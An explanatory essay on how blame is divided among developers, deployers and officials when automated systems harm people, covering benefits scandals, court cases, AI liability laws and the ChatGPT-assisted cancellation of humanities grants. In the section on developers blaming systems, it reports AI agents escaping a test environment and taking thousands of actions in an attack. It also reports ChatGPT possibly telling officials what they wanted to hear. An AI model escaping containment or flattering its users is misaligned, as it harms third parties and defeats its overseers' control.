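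A minister can't escape the higher figure by saying that nobody could have predicted this particular error. It is enough that the minister should have known that mistakes of this kind were likely, as Thompson argues about executives. Strong pressure to finish a job quickly, for example, makes people more likely to neglect safety, and an order to find large savings by a fixed date creates the same kind of pressure.

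### What the numbers leave out

Chockler and Halpern deliberately exclude intentions and alternatives from their definitions. They write that President Truman was undoubtedly in part responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but that to judge whether his decision was wrong, one would also have to consider what else he could have done. Their basic formula also ignores the size of each contribution. If one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on a porch that can hold only 999, and another dumps 100, the porch collapses and both get the same score. They suggest weighting the contributions to correct this.

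The formula also leaves out duty and authority, which is a more serious omission for an inquiry into a public body. Suppose a cleaner at the agency could have stopped the cuts by unplugging the server. The outcome depended on her leaving it plugged in, so the formula can give her the same responsibility as the minister. But it wasn't her job to inspect benefits decisions, and she had no right to halt them.

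Thompson describes the opposite case, in which an oil executive contributed less to a disaster than the workers on the rig. If the executive's failures were a dereliction of duty, they may still be among the disaster's most important causes. An investigator should therefore establish each party's duties and powers first. The formula is then useful mainly for testing excuses, such as a claim that one refusal would have made no difference.

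Investigators may also decide to name nobody. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, criticises the commission on the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001 for doing so. The commissioners complained in their report that "information was not shared" but did not identify who had failed to share it. Their reason was understandable, since one of their chairs thought that a list of culprits would have destroyed the commission's credibility. But the report left readers unable to tell whose job needed to change to prevent a repeat.

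### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office pays parents an allowance towards childcare. It wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud and ordered them to repay their benefits, which left many in serious financial trouble, according to DutchNews.nl's *Council of Europe slams the Netherlands over benefit scandal failings* (2021). The scandal brought down Mark Rutte's government in January 2021. A biased algorithm was only one of four contributions to the scandal, and different people were responsible for them, though many accounts focus on the algorithm.

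The tax office used a risk model to score applications and had staff check the highest-scoring ones. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that the office's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. The model learned from past cases how much weight to give each indicator, but people had chosen to include citizenship. This was a fault in the specification, since the model used citizenship as instructed.

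The recovery rule caused more of the financial damage, because parents who could not justify a small part of their claim might have to repay the whole allowance. In DutchNews.nl's *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021), Bert Marseille, a professor of public administration, objects to making someone repay €10,000 because they can't justify €10. Without that rule, a family that the model unfairly singled out would have faced an unpleasant check and a bill for about €10. Removing only the model might have meant checks for fewer foreign families, but anyone the office did check could still have lost everything. When a family was ruined because the model selected them and the rule made them repay everything, both were necessary for that outcome, so the people behind each have a responsibility of 1 on Chockler and Halpern's measure.

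The courts could have stopped the rule for everyone, but the Council of State, the country's highest court for such disputes, upheld it for years, until October 2019. Marseille argues that the law did not oblige the tax office to make these demands, so it did not oblige judges to approve them either. The judges had the authority to intervene and a duty to consider whether the demands were lawful, though they did not select the families or send the bills.

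The highest court's rulings also affect how much blame everyone else deserves. A junior official who doubted the rule could reasonably have been reassured when the court accepted it. Senior officials who chose to defend the rule before the court have a weaker excuse, because they helped produce the ruling they relied on.

Officials also ran their own investigations into groups of parents. A special team looked for childcare agencies that it suspected of organising fraud, then stopped payments to the parents who used them. In 2014 it did this to about 300 families who used the same agency, without first establishing that each family had cheated. Removing citizenship from the risk model would not have helped these families, because officials had picked them for the agency they used.

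The Council of Europe's *Venice Commission Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens in the Netherlands* (2021) reports that the Venice Commission, the Council's advisory body on constitutional law, found failings in "all branches of government" but judged that the country's safeguards had worked in the end. Both findings are fair, but any one official can easily disown a fault spread across all branches of government. Thompson's advice to describe outcomes narrowly helps here, because a narrow question has far fewer possible answers than "who caused the scandal?" An inquiry can ask who added citizenship to the model, who insisted on full repayment, who stopped payments to whole groups, and who upheld the demands.

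### Michigan's automatic findings of fraud

Calo and Citron mention Michigan among the American states that have used algorithms to decide on public benefits. Its unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. When a claimant and an employer gave different accounts of the claimant's work and pay, the system could send the claimant a questionnaire. If it received no satisfactory answer within about ten days, it could record a finding of fraud without a person deciding the case. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people no longer checked. The penalty could be four times the disputed amount, and the state could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

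The state later reviewed 22,427 of these automatic findings and concluded that 93 per cent did not involve fraud. By August 2017 it had reviewed 40,195 automatic findings, of which 85 per cent were wrong. It also reviewed 22,589 findings in which staff had played some part, and 44 per cent of those were wrong.

The 93 per cent often quoted as the error rate of MiDAS is the share of one batch of fraud findings that failed a later review. It does not measure the share of all claims that the system mishandled or the number of real frauds it missed.

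Agency staff took part in nearly ten thousand wrong findings of fraud, so automation cannot explain the whole failure. Automation probably made it much worse, but the automatic cases may have differed from the ones that staff handled. The gap between 85 and 44 per cent is therefore only a rough guide to how many errors human review would have prevented.

The state decided to let the system settle cases by itself and to treat silence as evidence of dishonesty. It ended the automatic findings in 2015, which shows that it had the power to end them. By the Chockler–Halpern measure, its responsibility for those findings is 1, whatever its contractors did.

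The contractors' share is harder to assess. Claimants sued the state and, in federal court, companies that had worked on the system, including Fast Enterprises and SAS. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held that claimants could seek damages from the state for violating their constitutional rights, and the state then agreed to a $20 million settlement. The settlement determined what the state would pay, but an investigator would still need the contracts to divide the fault. If the state specified the ten-day limit and the absence of human review, software that applied them worked as the state had specified. If a contractor's own matching method wrongly classified honest discrepancies as lies, the state had bought a faulty product, though it still chose to run it unsupervised.

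A buyer may be unable to tell the difference. Calo and Citron report that in the Arkansas home-care case, the agency and its partners admitted they had missed errors that the claimants uncovered, and had often lacked the expertise to find them. Their lack of expertise reduces the agency's blame for any particular error, but it is also a reason not to have delegated the decision.

### Whether the developer should have built the system to refuse

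Southtown's supplier might say it only sold the tool and the officials chose how to use it. This is a good defence if the supplier knew nothing of the town's plans. It is weaker if a salesman suggested the setting, or if the supplier had seen other towns use it to cut off people who qualified for support.

There is a serious case for building systems that refuse to help harmful deployers. A town that replaces its clerks with obedient software loses people who might have objected. A developer can restore some of that resistance across all its customers at once, and before anyone is hurt, whereas courts and auditors usually act afterwards.

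But software often can't recognise a harmful instruction. An order to count any three months of the year looks like ordinary administration unless the system also has the published rule and evidence that the council has not changed it. A system built to refuse doubtful orders might also refuse honest towns. Refusal could also be undemocratic, because a council may lawfully adopt a harsh policy after an open vote, and few people want a software company to overrule it.

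Making systems more obedient also has a downside. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that many current techniques for aligning AI plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, because they make systems more useful to people with bad aims. An update that stopped the software from misreading rules would have saved Northtown's households their rent money, but in Southtown it would only have made the software apply the hidden rule more reliably.

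Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think this trade-off depends on the technique and the circumstances, and they argue that some approaches could in principle improve alignment without making misuse easier. They are mainly concerned with far more capable future systems, but suggest that the same trade-off may exist today with less at stake. They recommend making systems more robust, developing ways to control them and, above all, governing their use well.

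Good governance could be simple for a benefits office. The supplier could have the software print its counting method on every letter and require anyone who changes a legal rule to enter the law or council vote that authorises the change. The software would not have to assess whether the policy was fair. Southtown's officials could still have changed the rule, but four thousand households would have received letters describing it.

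### What developers let deployers demand

Leading AI developers publish rules for their customers, and some would apply to Southtown. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid customers to automate high-stakes decisions without human review in sensitive areas, including housing and essential government services. Software that ends rent support without an official deciding each case would break this rule. However, a town could appear to comply by paying someone to approve 400 files a day.

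Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells the model to treat a deployer much as an employee would treat a fairly trusted employer. Claude should generally follow an unusual instruction if it plausibly has a legitimate business reason, even an unstated one. The more harmful an instruction could be, the less benefit of the doubt the deployer gets. Deployers may restrict what Claude does for users but may not turn it against users' basic interests.

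That last protection is valuable to someone talking to a company's chatbot. But Southtown's households would never talk to the system that cut them off, so they would not be its users. Under the constitution, Claude should also consider harm to other people. But it could judge that harm only from what the town chose to show it, and a deployer can hide its goal from the model as well as from the public.

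The same document treats the need for many people's cooperation as a safeguard. People who wanted to seize power illegitimately have usually needed the help of soldiers, officials and ordinary citizens, any of whom could refuse. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to help with such attempts too. Involving many people can therefore make a wrong harder to commit, even though it makes fault harder to assign afterwards. A system that never refuses removes this safeguard, but fault remains hard to assign.

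Developers can also choose who gets a model. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) describes how Anthropic released Mythos 5, the less restricted of two models, only through a programme for trusted customers. Anthropic had found little misaligned behaviour but feared what people could do with the model's hacking skills. Screening customers makes sense for such dangerous abilities, but it would not have caught Southtown, because a town council looks like a respectable customer.

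### When a developer blames its customer

A developer has its own reason to misdescribe a failure. If its system goes wrong, the developer can say the customer misused it, even if the customer was only careless and meant no harm.

A fatal crash in Florida in 2019 led to a dispute of this kind. The driver was using Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires the driver's attention. He looked down for a dropped phone and hit a parked vehicle, killing a young woman standing nearby. Tesla said the driver was solely at fault. The victims' lawyers replied that Tesla had designed Autopilot for controlled-access highways but let drivers switch it on elsewhere. In August 2025 a jury assigned two-thirds of the responsibility to the driver and one-third to Tesla, which said it would appeal.

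Juries have to make these shares of fault add up to 100 percent to divide the damages. But morally, the driver's carelessness could be very serious without making Tesla's design choice any less serious. Tesla could foresee that some drivers would stop paying attention, since any driver might.

A claim of misuse is more convincing if the developer ruled out the use beforehand. Northpointe, for example, had a fair answer in the Loomis case because it had said that COMPAS was not designed for sentencing. Cooper and colleagues point out that companies now release general-purpose models that other people adapt to particular tasks. A company that has not specified the intended use well enough may share the blame when an adaptation causes harm. A warning is a weaker defense if the developer knows that customers ignore it and keeps helping them do so.

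Investigators can test a developer's claim of misuse by running the system again in a way the developer permits. Suppose Northtown's supplier says the town misused the software by importing income records in the wrong format. If the software still counts scattered months when the records are in the right format, the format did not cause the error.

Developers may also call an error an unavoidable feature of machine learning. Cooper and colleagues imagine a tool for detecting skin cancer that its developers expect, based on tests, to be 94 per cent accurate. If it is that accurate in use, they can fairly say they expected some mistakes, provided they told the hospitals. If its accuracy drops well below 94 per cent, they may still dismiss the drop as a "bug" when the cause is careless testing, or patients who differ from those in the training data.

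Even without a customer to blame, a developer that deploys its own system can blame the system. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and took roughly 17,600 actions over several days. DeBardeleben objects to saying that the model "went rogue", because it was still pursuing the objective OpenAI had given it. OpenAI had told it to attempt advanced hacking, weakened its tendency to refuse such tasks, and relied on a barrier that failed.

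METR's finding that the incident was misalignment can also be right, because an agent can stick to its goal and still break a limit on how to pursue it. OpenAI remains responsible for the instructions, the weakened refusals and the barrier, no matter how much fault an investigator finds in the model's behaviour.

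## What courts and statutes accept as an excuse

A household may have to sue a town to recover lost rent money, and the town's lawyers can offer many of the same excuses as its press office. Courts rarely accept the excuse that a machine acted alone. They more often accept excuses that blame another company or a human official, though this depends on the country, the kind of loss and sometimes the date the software went on sale.

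### "The AI acted on its own"

Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed someone may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants may still raise any other affirmative defence, which is a reason they should not be liable even if the claimant's facts are right. They may also present evidence about causation, whether they could have foreseen the harm, and the fault of "any other person or entity".

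Two business groups feared that courts would read the bill as a ban on any evidence about how an AI system behaved, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025). In September 2025, legislators added the list of defences that defendants can still raise, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025). They apparently did so to answer that objection.

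*Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025) quotes Krell, who wrote the bill, calling it a "simple but powerful guardrail". The law firm Baker Botts describes the ban as "narrow but targeted", which seems more accurate, because the Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had ever won with the barred argument, and claimants still have to prove every part of their case.

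If Northtown were in California, AB 316 would bar it from defending itself by saying that the software misread the rule on its own. The town could still argue that it had tested the software on two thousand old claims, found no errors and had no reason to expect any. In both arguments, the software did something unexpected, but the second is about what the town's officials did, which a court could check. The town could also blame its supplier. AB 316 applies only to arguments in a lawsuit, so Southtown's officials could still tell newspapers that the algorithm made an error.

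The best-known attempt at this excuse comes from Canada. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could apply within 90 days of buying a ticket, even after travelling, but a page linked in that reply said they could not apply after travelling. Moffatt bought two tickets at full price, and Air Canada refused a refund.

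In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers summarised this as suggesting that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity", a phrase that many accounts, including the California committees' analyses, wrongly attribute to the airline. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", held that the chatbot was just a part of the website, and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

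The result did not depend on whether the chatbot had misread the airline's policy or somebody had given it the wrong text, and nobody established which had happened. Rivers applied the ordinary law of negligence and found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, so his decision did not make the airline liable for everything a chatbot might say. A company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have had a better defence, and other courts do not have to follow a small-claims tribunal.

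Rivers also relied on a rule about missing evidence. Air Canada was best placed to show what the reduced fare would have been but produced no evidence, so he assumed that the evidence would not have helped it. If a deployer blames its software but fails, without a good explanation, to produce the software's instructions, a court might similarly assume that the instructions would not have helped the deployer.

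Courts cannot simply treat an AI system as a careless employee. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that an employer is liable for an employee's wrong only if the employee breached a legal duty, and software has none. Rivers avoided the problem by treating the chatbot as part of the airline's website. An American court did much the same in 2026 when it treated ChatGPT as the government's instrument.

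A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, is stricter than AB 316. It would make developers of the most advanced models liable for catastrophic harm even without proof of carelessness, and they could not defend themselves by showing that a model acted "unexpectedly or contrary to its design". Genuine misalignment would not help their defense, whereas under AB 316 it can still help a defendant show that the harm was unforeseeable.

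### "The vendor built it"

The European Union's AI Act weakens this excuse by giving duties to both the provider and the deployer of an AI system. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into use under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority. Systems that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits count as "high-risk" under the Act. The provider of such a system must manage its risks, test it, document it and design it so that people can oversee it. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to do it. A public body must also assess how the system could affect people's fundamental rights before first using it.

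A deployer takes on the provider's duties if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market
- substantially modifies a high-risk system
- changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk

The county that used a language model to decide heating grants is an example of the third. If the model's developer had sold it for general use, the county would probably become the provider of a high-risk benefits system, and it could not excuse itself by saying that somebody else built the model. Southtown would probably remain a deployer, because changing a setting that the supplier planned for is not a substantial modification. But Southtown would still have duties of its own, and a competent overseer would have noticed which months the software was counting.

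These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems such as those in benefits offices, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts. The Act's bans on a few practices have applied since February 2025, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Until the high-risk duties start, an investigator can use them as a list of what a careful deployer would do, but failing to meet them does not prove that a deployer broke the law.

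The Act also excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. It therefore probably would not have covered Robodebt's averaging, although the averaging did as much damage as many AI systems could.

Breaking the AI Act can lead to a fine, but the Act does not compensate victims. A separate AI Liability Directive would have made claims easier, but the EU abandoned it in early 2025, as *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) notes. Victims can instead claim under the new Product Liability Directive, which treats software, including AI, as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A claimant must prove that the product was defective and caused damage, but not that anyone was careless.

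Under the directive, courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume a defect if one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. It cannot reduce what it owes an injured person by showing that a third party also contributed to the harm, but it may be able to recover some of the money from that party. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it to others becomes liable as a manufacturer.

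The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial loss. It therefore applies when a faulty diagnostic system injures a patient, but not when a tenant loses £4,000 because software misread a benefits rule, however obvious the defect.

In the United States, *Mobley v. Workday* tests the opposite excuse, a vendor's claim that its customers made the decisions. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used Workday's software to screen applicants, and all of them rejected him. He sued Workday for race, age and disability discrimination, and Workday replied that it was not the employer.

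In July 2024 the federal judge Rita Lin let much of the case go ahead, because American discrimination law covers employers' agents as well as employers, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that companies had handed Workday a traditional part of their job, rejecting some applicants and advancing others. She contrasted this with using a spreadsheet to sort applicants, which delegates no judgment to the spreadsheet's maker. In May 2025 she let Mobley pursue the age claim on behalf of other applicants over forty. Both rulings decided only whether the claims could proceed, not whether the software discriminated.

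Lin's reasoning can make a vendor liable without releasing its customers from liability, which is consistent with the earlier argument that one party's fault does not reduce another's. Under this reasoning, the more a vendor promises that its software will choose good candidates by itself, the harder it is for the vendor to argue later that the software merely applied the customer's criteria.

Proposed American laws would divide liability between developers and deployers differently. Under the AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, a deployer could be liable as a developer if it substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. A deployer could also be liable in the developer's place if the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, according to a US Senate Judiciary Committee summary. A second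 model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would treat the developer of an advanced model as its manufacturer unless someone else had altered it substantially and unforeseeably. It would also void contracts that pass the developer's liability on to business customers.

### "An official made the final decision"

A public body may admit that it used AI but insist that an official made the decision. The distinction matters in British law because, since 5 February 2026, people have had specific rights when a public authority or company uses their personal data to make a significant decision about them solely by automated means. Huq explains in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (2026) that Article 22C of the UK's data protection rules entitles them to information about the decision, a chance to make their case, human intervention and a way to contest the result.

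Those rights do not apply if a human was meaningfully involved, even if AI strongly influenced the outcome. A signature alone should not be enough, so a decision would still be "solely automated" in law if the official who signed it approves 400 files a day without reading them. But the authority is usually the first to judge whether its own official was meaningfully involved, and a tenant who receives a signed letter can't tell how long anyone spent on the file. The evidence described earlier, such as time per case, could help a court decide.

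European Union law covers some of this gap. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score from the German agency SCHUFA was itself an automated decision if a lender relied heavily on it to accept or refuse a customer. So a public body could not escape the rules on automated decisions just by having an official act on a score. British courts do not have to follow that ruling.

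Even when a British official did make the decision, a claimant can still question whether the official knew enough to make it. The duty to inquire comes from a 1976 dispute between the education secretary and Tameside council, near Manchester. The newly elected council wanted to keep the grammar schools that its predecessor had agreed to replace. The secretary doubted that the council could select pupils in time, because teachers were threatening not to cooperate, and he ordered it to carry out the old plan. He lost in the House of Lords, then the highest court. Lord Diplock held that a decision-maker must ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. The secretary had not found out whether the council could select pupils without the teachers' help.

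Huq argues that an official who relies heavily on an AI recommendation may need to inquire into whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as into the facts of the case. This seems right, since an official who has no idea how often a system is wrong can't judge how much weight to give its advice. But in a 2014 case about where to rebury Richard III, the High Court held that authorities mostly decide for themselves how far to inquire. Judges intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information, not merely because further checks would have been sensible.

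Suppose Northtown's officials approved each cut themselves after reading a favourable test report from the supplier. They might well satisfy the duty to inquire, even though an hour spent reading tenants' letters would have exposed the error. Huq notes that the administrative lawyer Paul Craig doubts whether the usual standard is demanding enough when AI contributes significantly to a decision. Huq replies that courts can demand more inquiry within the existing test. Both approaches would probably require more of Northtown than reading a supplier's report, but until judges adopt one of them, officials who sign off on the cuts have a stronger defence in court than they should.

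The duty to inquire is less useful against Southtown, because its officials knew exactly how the software counted. Tenants there would have a stronger argument that the town had no power to depart from its published rule. That argument would be the same if clerks had done the counting, just as Robodebt's averaging would have been unlawful if done by hand.

### "The system only applied the rules"

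A court can strike down a system's instructions even if the system followed them exactly. South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant, launched in May 2020, pays R370 a month (about US$23) to people with almost no income. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), by the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, describes the court case over how the government vetted applicants.

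Under regulations from April 2022, people could apply only online, and in many cases officials treated the result of an automated check as final. The check searched government databases and applicants' bank accounts. It could count any deposit as income, including a loan or money held for somebody else. An applicant whose sister sent R1,000 to pay for a relative's funeral could therefore appear to have an income. Appeals were also online-only.

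The number of people receiving the grant fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022, although the government had estimated that about 18.3 million were eligible. The fall does not show how many refusals were wrong, because both the regulations and the technology had changed. But the government was also able to cut the grant's budget by billions of rand.

In January 2025 the High Court declared several of the regulations unconstitutional and invalid, including those that authorised the bank and database checks. The court did not need to find a malfunction, because the system was treating deposits as the regulations allowed. The government appealed, and in late August 2026 the case was awaiting a hearing in the Supreme Court of Appeal. In South Africa an appeal normally suspends a High Court order, so applicants could not assume the ruling would change anything immediately.

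The ruling is useful as an example of a court focusing on the people who wrote the software's rules rather than on the software, though it does not make automated decisions unlawful in general. The lawsuit did not establish whether the rule writers wanted to exclude eligible applicants or had not thought about loans from relatives.

### How liability affects the label a party prefers

The parties choose between "misalignment", "misuse" and "error" knowing that the label may determine who pays. A developer accused of negligence wants to show that the harm was unforeseeable or that its customer was careless. If the claim is about a defective product, the developer prefers to blame changes the customer made later. A deployer usually prefers to blame a defect that was there from the start and that it could not have found. It may also avoid admitting that it intended the harm, because liability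 insurance often excludes intentional harm.

American law leaves much room for such arguments. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that few precedents establish who must pay for damage an AI agent causes, or how careful its developer has to be. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks nevertheless argue that existing liability laws would work better than new rules.

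The SAFE AI Act, which was still a discussion draft in early December 2026, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Its congressional sponsors' wider plan includes civil penalties and would let states adopt stronger protections (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*).

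Suppose Northtown tells an AI agent to confirm every tenant's income "by any available means", and the agent breaks into a letting company's computers and destroys £200,000 of records. If a rule like the draft's applied, the town would call the break-in unintended, because nobody there wanted a crime. The developer would reply that the town had asked for any available means, and the break-in was one. Liability for the £200,000 would depend on whether the prompt made the break-in "intended".

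A court would have to decide whose intention counted, and whether people intend everything that their words permit. Großmann identified this difficulty, but here both parties also have a financial reason to decide after the harm what they meant. Written limits would help. The break-in would clearly be the model's departure from its instructions if the town had told the agent to use only documents that tenants had supplied, and clearly the town's choice if an official had written that hacking was fine.

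Other proposals would give the parties less reason to fight over the label. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make both the operators and the developers of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents. Neither party could then escape liability simply by blaming the other, though they would still argue over their shares. According to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026), the draft CLAIM Act from Representative Lori Trahan would make it easier for third parties to sue developers.

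Ramakrishnan, writing about negligence law and advanced AI, also expects the threat of lawsuits to make developers less willing to investigate and disclose poorly understood risks. A company that studies why its model broke into a computer creates evidence that a claimant can use against it. An investigator therefore has good reason not to treat the absence of a developer's report as evidence that the model behaved well. Ramakrishnan concludes that society also needs regulation that applies before harm occurs, with government or independent experts doing some of the checking.

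### Where liability and moral fault come apart

A party can be found liable without having done anything wrong. Under the EU's new directive, a manufacturer that tested its product carefully may still have to pay for a defect. The usual justification is that the manufacturer profits from the product and can spread the cost across its customers, while the victim can do neither. Similarly, a deployer that has to pay because the developer is insolvent may be no more to blame than it was when the developer was solvent.

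Officials can also ignore a warning and still escape liability if the law does not compensate the kind of loss they caused, the public body has immunity, or the claimant missed the deadline to sue. British courts usually cancel an unlawful decision and tell the authority to decide again, but they seldom award damages for the unlawfulness alone. A tenant unlawfully denied rent support may therefore recover the support but receive nothing for being evicted in the meantime.

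Legal claims also tend to end with an organisation paying. If Southtown had to repay its four thousand households, the money would come from its taxpayers, including some of those tenants. The officials who changed the counting rule and told the council about better software would owe nothing unless somebody pursued them separately.

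## A complete example: the humanities grants cancelled with ChatGPT

In April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds scholarship, archives, museum exhibitions and documentaries. The grants were worth over $100 million, and two officials had used ChatGPT to help choose which to cancel. Officials who blame software seldom have to show anyone the instructions they gave it, but in this case officials had to hand over their instructions, spreadsheets and emails, and then answer questions under oath.

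Three scholarly societies, the Authors Guild and seven grant holders sued. On 7 May 2026, the federal judge Colleen McMahon ruled in their favour (*Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*). She held that the cancellations violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech and the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, and that the officials who cancelled the grants had no legal power to do so.

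### What the officials asked for

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump ordered agencies to end grants related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) or "environmental justice", "to the maximum extent allowed by law". In a second order that day, he told them to stop funding "gender ideology". On 26 February, he gave agency heads 30 days to review their grants in consultation with the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which he had created to cut spending.

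NEH staff first rated every grant awarded since January 2021 as having a high, medium, low or no connection to the subjects in the orders. DOGE then sent Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, two men in their twenties who had never worked in government, managed grants or judged a humanities project.

Before they met the agency's leaders on 12 March, Fox had searched its grant descriptions for words such as "gay", "tribal", "equality" and "melting pot". He had sorted the grants into lists he called "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants", and he later admitted that these labels were subjective. One of the "Craziest Grants" would have let people explore Native American sites in the Southwest through virtual reality.

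Fox then looked for more grants to cancel among those the agency's staff had rated as unconnected to the orders. He gave ChatGPT the short description of each grant and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to begin with yes or no and explain why in fewer than 120 characters. He did not define DEI, and he testified that he did not know how ChatGPT understood the term.

This prompt was as much a policy choice as the fraud threshold in the earlier example. The words "at all" meant that even the slightest connection counted against a grant. The prompt also gave ChatGPT no option to answer that the description was too short to tell. Fox did not ask about a project's quality or what the grant holder had promised to do.

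The keywords and the prompt also flagged work that Congress had told the agency to support. The law that created the NEH directs it to fund projects that reflect "the diversity and richness of our American cultural heritage", including the cultures of minority and tribal communities. McMahon found no sign that Fox or Cavanaugh had read the law.

The evidence about the goal is inconsistent. Trump's orders were about particular subjects, but Cavanaugh's first spreadsheet, which listed 1,295 grants, was titled "Biden Grants". Michael McDonald, then the agency's acting chair, testified that the aim was to "start afresh". Adam Wolfson, who later succeeded him, testified that Fox and Cavanaugh had made clear they wanted to end any grant that did not fit the new administration's priorities, whether or not it involved DEI.

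The letters to grant holders cited "the President's agenda" and did not mention DEI. They also said the grants failed to comply with their terms, though nobody at DOGE had checked whether they did. The administration was open about its dislike of DEI, and in May 2025 DOGE announced on X that future grants would go to "non-DEI, pro-America causes". Officials were less open about wanting to clear out the previous administration's grants, and they concealed who was choosing which grants to cancel and how. The case therefore does not fit neatly into one of the four kinds in the table of the two invented towns.

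### What ChatGPT did

Many of the answers were absurd. These are some of the projects that ChatGPT connected to DEI:

| Project | ChatGPT's reason |
|---|---|
| Recovering damaged ancient texts attributed to Moses | They offer insight into Jewish thought |
| A history of how the plastics industry changed American building codes | The industry influenced city officials |
| A new edition of the surviving laws of ancient Rome | It adds to the understanding of Roman history and law |
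| Preserving recordings of Boston Pops concerts from 1958 to 1979 | It shares "valuable cultural heritage" |
| An exhibition about whaling, with a full-size whale skeleton | It aims to be "inclusive" |
| A medical humanities course at Georgetown University | It improves the well-being of students |

It is harder to say whether ChatGPT departed from its instructions. The answer about Roman law was wrong on any ordinary meaning of DEI. But the whaling museum's description contained the word "inclusive", and a very literal reader might agree that it related to DEI "at all". Without a definition of DEI, nobody can say exactly how many answers were wrong.

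Other answers matched what Fox wanted. ChatGPT flagged *My Underground Mother*, a documentary about Jewish women whom the Nazis used as slave labour, because it dealt with violence against women and "marginalized voices". Fox testified that he agreed, and called the project "inherently related to DEI".

McMahon suggested that ChatGPT may have inferred from the repeated question that its users wanted reasons to cancel grants, and supplied them. She was guessing, and cited the lack of reasoning in the answers, but Fox's 120-character limit had left little room for it. An investigator could get better evidence from a replay test, running the same descriptions again with a definition of DEI and permission to answer "unclear". If the model still classified the Boston Pops grant as DEI, the model would be largely at fault. Otherwise, the prompt would be.

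The agency's staff had already done something like a substitution test, because they had found no connection to DEI in grants that ChatGPT later flagged. But the staff had rated the grants on a scale, and nobody had asked them to look for even a slight connection. We therefore know that Fox's method gave different results from trained people's, but not how much of the difference came from his wording and how much from the model.

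### Why the errors did not clear the officials

Fox and Cavanaugh could easily have found the worst mistakes. One person could read a thousand of ChatGPT's explanations in under three hours, at ten seconds each. McMahon found no evidence that either man seriously checked whether the explanations made sense. The government could not name any grant that Fox had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT. The two men had not looked at any of the applications either. Cavanaugh testified that they relied on the descriptions in the spreadsheet, which he considered thorough.

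On McMahon's reasoning, the officials would have broken the law even if the system's answers had been coherent, though the incoherent ones made the process look worse. A more accurate system would have spared the Roman laws and the Boston Pops, but it would still have flagged the documentary about Jewish women and a study of deaths at government boarding schools for Native American children. McMahon held that it was illegal for the government to cancel those grants because of the views it saw in them.

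ChatGPT may also have had less effect on the number of grants cancelled than its errors suggest. The officials' final lists contained about 1,477 grants to cancel. McMahon found that the officials had ended 1,057 of these solely because they connected the grants with DEI, so roughly 400 others lost their funding on other grounds. Only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived, most of them for archival projects such as the papers of George Washington. Cavanaugh confirmed that a grant related to DEI could not be on the list to keep, but the officials clearly cancelled grants unrelated to DEI as well.

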